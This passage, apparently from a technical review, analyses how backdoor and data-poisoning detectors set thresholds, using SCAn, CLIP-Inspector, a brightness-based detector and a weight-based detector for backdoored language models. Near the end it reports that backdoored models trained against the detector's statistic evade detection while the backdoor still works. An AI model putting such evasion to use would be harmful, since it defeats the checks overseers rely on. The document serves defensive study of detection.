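Both guarantees require the clean images to come from the same distribution as future clean inputs and to have independent scores. The method that Xian and colleagues use in practice does not strictly meet the second condition. It scores an input by its Mahalanobis distance from the mean of the clean images, and estimates the mean and covariance from the same images used to set the limit.

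Those images look closer to the mean than new ones do. With 1,000 images, 512 dimensions and an ordinary covariance estimate, a new clean image's squared distance would average about twice theirs. Xian and colleagues reduce this gap by pulling the covariance estimate toward a simpler matrix, and the false positive rates they measured stayed close to the stated limits.

They also explain that they can't give a similar guarantee for the TPR because the defender doesn't know what poisoned inputs look like, and without some assumption about them, nobody can prove how many a detector will catch. On GTSRB, their method had an AUC of 0.99 for BadNets but only 0.71 for TaCT. If clean and triggered inputs had normally distributed scores with equal spread, the method would catch about 95% of triggered inputs for BadNets and 19% for TaCT at an FPR of 5%.

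To guarantee a label-level rate for SCAn, a defender would need the scores of clean labels instead of clean images. The direct calculation requires 299 independent clean labels for a rate of 1% per label. CIFAR-10 provides ten, so the defender would have to train many models on clean data. Most defenders don't have enough trusted data for that, and the labels would not be independent anyway, because they would come from the same ten classes.

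### Thresholds chosen on labelled examples

A defender who has both clean and poisoned examples can use them to choose a threshold. *CLIP-Inspector* suggests the threshold that maximizes Youden's J, which equals TPR − FPR and is unrelated to SCAn's statistic.

For a detector of backdoored models, this requires a collection of models that the defender already knows to be clean or backdoored. *CLIP-Inspector* instead used the fixed threshold of 2 for its main result, in which it classified 47 of 50 models correctly. The three errors were one false alarm and two misses, all on datasets whose classes the model had trouble telling apart.

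Youden's J gives the same weight to the TPR and the FPR, however rare poisoning is. The three errors correspond to a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 10%, which gives a respectable J of 0.85. But if one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, fewer than 1% of the flagged models would be backdoored. A defender who screens many models would do better to weigh the two kinds of error by their cost and frequency. (With only ten clean models, the FPR of 10% is a rough estimate.)

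The calibrated threshold also depends on which poisoned examples the defender uses. In the worked example, 1,000 poisoned images give an index of 37. If all clean labels stayed below 4, every threshold between 4 and 37 would separate the two perfectly, with a Youden's J of 1. A defender who calibrated on such strong attacks could choose a threshold of 20 and then miss the attack with 500 images, whose index is 18. Calibration is useful only if it includes attacks about as weak as those the defender wants to catch, and the defender doesn't know how weak the next attack will be.

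### P-values from the other labels

Another approach converts a label's score into a p-value, the probability that a clean label would score at least as high. The defender fits a distribution to the scores of the other labels and computes the probability from its tail. This makes the false-alarm rate explicit, and the defender can adjust it for the number of labels.

The invented scores from the first example of the anomaly index show how much the p-value depends on the tail of the assumed distribution. Nine clean labels have a mean $J$ of 3,232 and a standard deviation of 50, and label 10 has a $J$ of 3,776. If we treat these as the exact mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, the p-value for label 10 is about $10^{-27}$. Student's t distribution, which accounts for estimating the parameters from only nine labels, gives about 3 in a million. Testing all ten labels raises the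 chance of a false alarm to at most about 3 in 100,000.

Both p-values are small enough to flag the label, but they differ by more than 20 orders of magnitude even though both assume normal scores. Nine values contain almost no information about such a remote tail. A p-value based only on ranks would need no fitted distribution, but with ten labels it could never be lower than 1 in 10.

This method is also more vulnerable than the MAD to an attack with two targets. If label 2 has the same high score as label 10, it raises the standard deviation of the nine comparison labels to 185. The p-value for label 10 then rises to about 0.02, or 0.2 after the adjustment for ten labels. With the median and MAD, the index was 7.31, just below e², so a slightly lower threshold would have flagged both labels.

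### A built-in threshold

Some detectors do not require the user to choose a threshold. In *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024) make this a requirement for a practical detector, which must also work without clean data. They count SCAn as meeting the first requirement because it uses a hypothesis test, although Tang and colleagues chose its threshold, e², in advance.

Their own method brightens an image by multiplying its pixel values by different factors and checks whether the model's prediction changes. A strong trigger tends to keep the prediction at the target label, while an ordinary image eventually gets a different one. But a faint trigger can disappear when bright pixels reach their maximum value, and an ordinary image of a dark object may keep its label because the object remains recognisable.

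To reduce these errors, the method learns a mask that keeps the part of the image that contains the trigger. Each factor scores +1 if it leaves the prediction unchanged and −1 if it changes it. The method flags an image if the average score is above zero, so with 11 factors, six unchanged predictions are enough. The method alternates between flagging images and adjusting the mask so that the predictions for flagged images stay the same.

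A threshold of zero is thus a majority vote. It looks less arbitrary than e², but the result still depends on the range of brightness factors, which Pal and colleagues had to choose. The FPR also varied between datasets, from 10% to 16% on CIFAR-10 to less than 1% on Tiny ImageNet and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The poison ratio was 10% in most tests.

In the BadNets test on CIFAR-10, the method found all the poisoned images but also flagged about 7,000 clean ones. Retraining without the flagged images reduced the model's accuracy from 88.4% to 81.4%. In the blended-trigger test on the ImageNet subset, the method flagged only 0.3% of clean images and found 93.5% of the poisoned ones, but the retrained model still assigned 89.3% of triggered images to the target label.

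In one test with a low poison ratio, Adap-Blend poisoned 0.3% of CIFAR-10, or 150 images. The method found 90.4% of them, a good result at a π of about 3%, but it also flagged 12% of clean images. The list of flagged images would therefore contain about 136 poisoned images and 6,000 clean ones. Against DFST, an attack whose trigger is a learned change of image style, the method's AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.575, only slightly better than chance.

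### Calibration under changed conditions

Clean examples are informative only if they resemble the case the defender wants to test. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a clear example from a detector for language models. The detector compares the weights of a fine-tuned model, which has been trained further on new data, with those of the original model. It measures how strongly the change in weights acts on each token, a word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. It then standardises these values against a few clean fine-tuned models and uses the highest standardised value as the suspect model's score.

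Khilar set the threshold at the highest score among other clean models. This threshold flagged every backdoored model in the study, but also two of six clean ones. Both had been fine-tuned at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and their scores were 5% and 6% above the threshold. Khilar then rescaled each model's weight changes to the typical size in clean models before computing the score. This removed both false alarms, and the detector still flagged all the backdoored models in that test.

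The number of clean models also matters. If a new clean model is comparable to the $m$ models that set the threshold, it will exceed the highest of them with probability $1/(m+1)$. Khilar had only one clean model for one of the three architectures, so this probability was one half.

SCAn would have similar problems if a defender applied a threshold to $J$ directly. In the worked example, the e² threshold corresponds to a $J$ of 1.25 per image. Small classes have a higher baseline, so a clean GTSRB class with 250 images would score about 1.3 and be flagged. The median and MAD correct for changes that affect all labels alike, much as Khilar's rescaling does, but not for unequal class sizes.

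Normalisation can also remove the signal. Khilar's method identifies the trigger as the token with the highest score in any of several layers. Some layers produce high scores even in clean models, so Khilar tried dividing each layer's scores by the highest score a clean model produced there. The method then identified a trigger token in three of eight ordinary backdoored models, down from all eight.

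The trigger left the clearest trace in the layers with the highest clean scores, so the division reduced that trace along with the clean scores. The clean scores were also unreliable, since those of two clean models could differ by a factor of two to three in the same layer.

### Attacks with little poison

Calibration can keep the false-alarm rate at a chosen level, but it doesn't strengthen the trace an attack leaves. Khilar trained eight backdoored models with a penalty on the statistic the method uses. The method did not identify the trigger in any of them, although the backdoor worked on every triggered prompt. A defender who calibrates on clean models would not notice this, because the clean models' scores stay the same.

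For SCAn, a small π has a similar effect without any special effort by the attacker. If a defender knew the exact median and spread of the clean labels' scores, for instance from many clean models trained in the same way, a threshold of 3.3 would flag 1% of clean datasets with ten labels. SCAn has to estimate the spread, so it needs a threshold of about e² for the same rate. The table applies both thresholds to the worked example, assuming that a poisoned label's index varies between trained models as much as a clean label's.

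| Poisoned images | π | Typical index | Chance of flagging the label at 3.3 | Chance at e² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 4.8% | 5.9 | over 99% | 7% |
| 200 | 3.8% | 4.6 | 90% | 0.3% |
| 150 | 2.9% | 3.2 | 46% | almost 0% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 2 | 10% | almost 0% |
| 50 | 1.0% | 1 | 1% | almost 0% |

Ideal calibration would help a lot against attacks with 150 to 250 poisoned images, although below about 215 the defender would still not know which images to remove. With 50 poisoned images, SCAn would flag the poisoned label about as often as it raises a false alarm on a clean dataset. To catch that attack half the time, the defender would have to lower the threshold to about 1, which would also flag 98% of clean datasets with ten labels.
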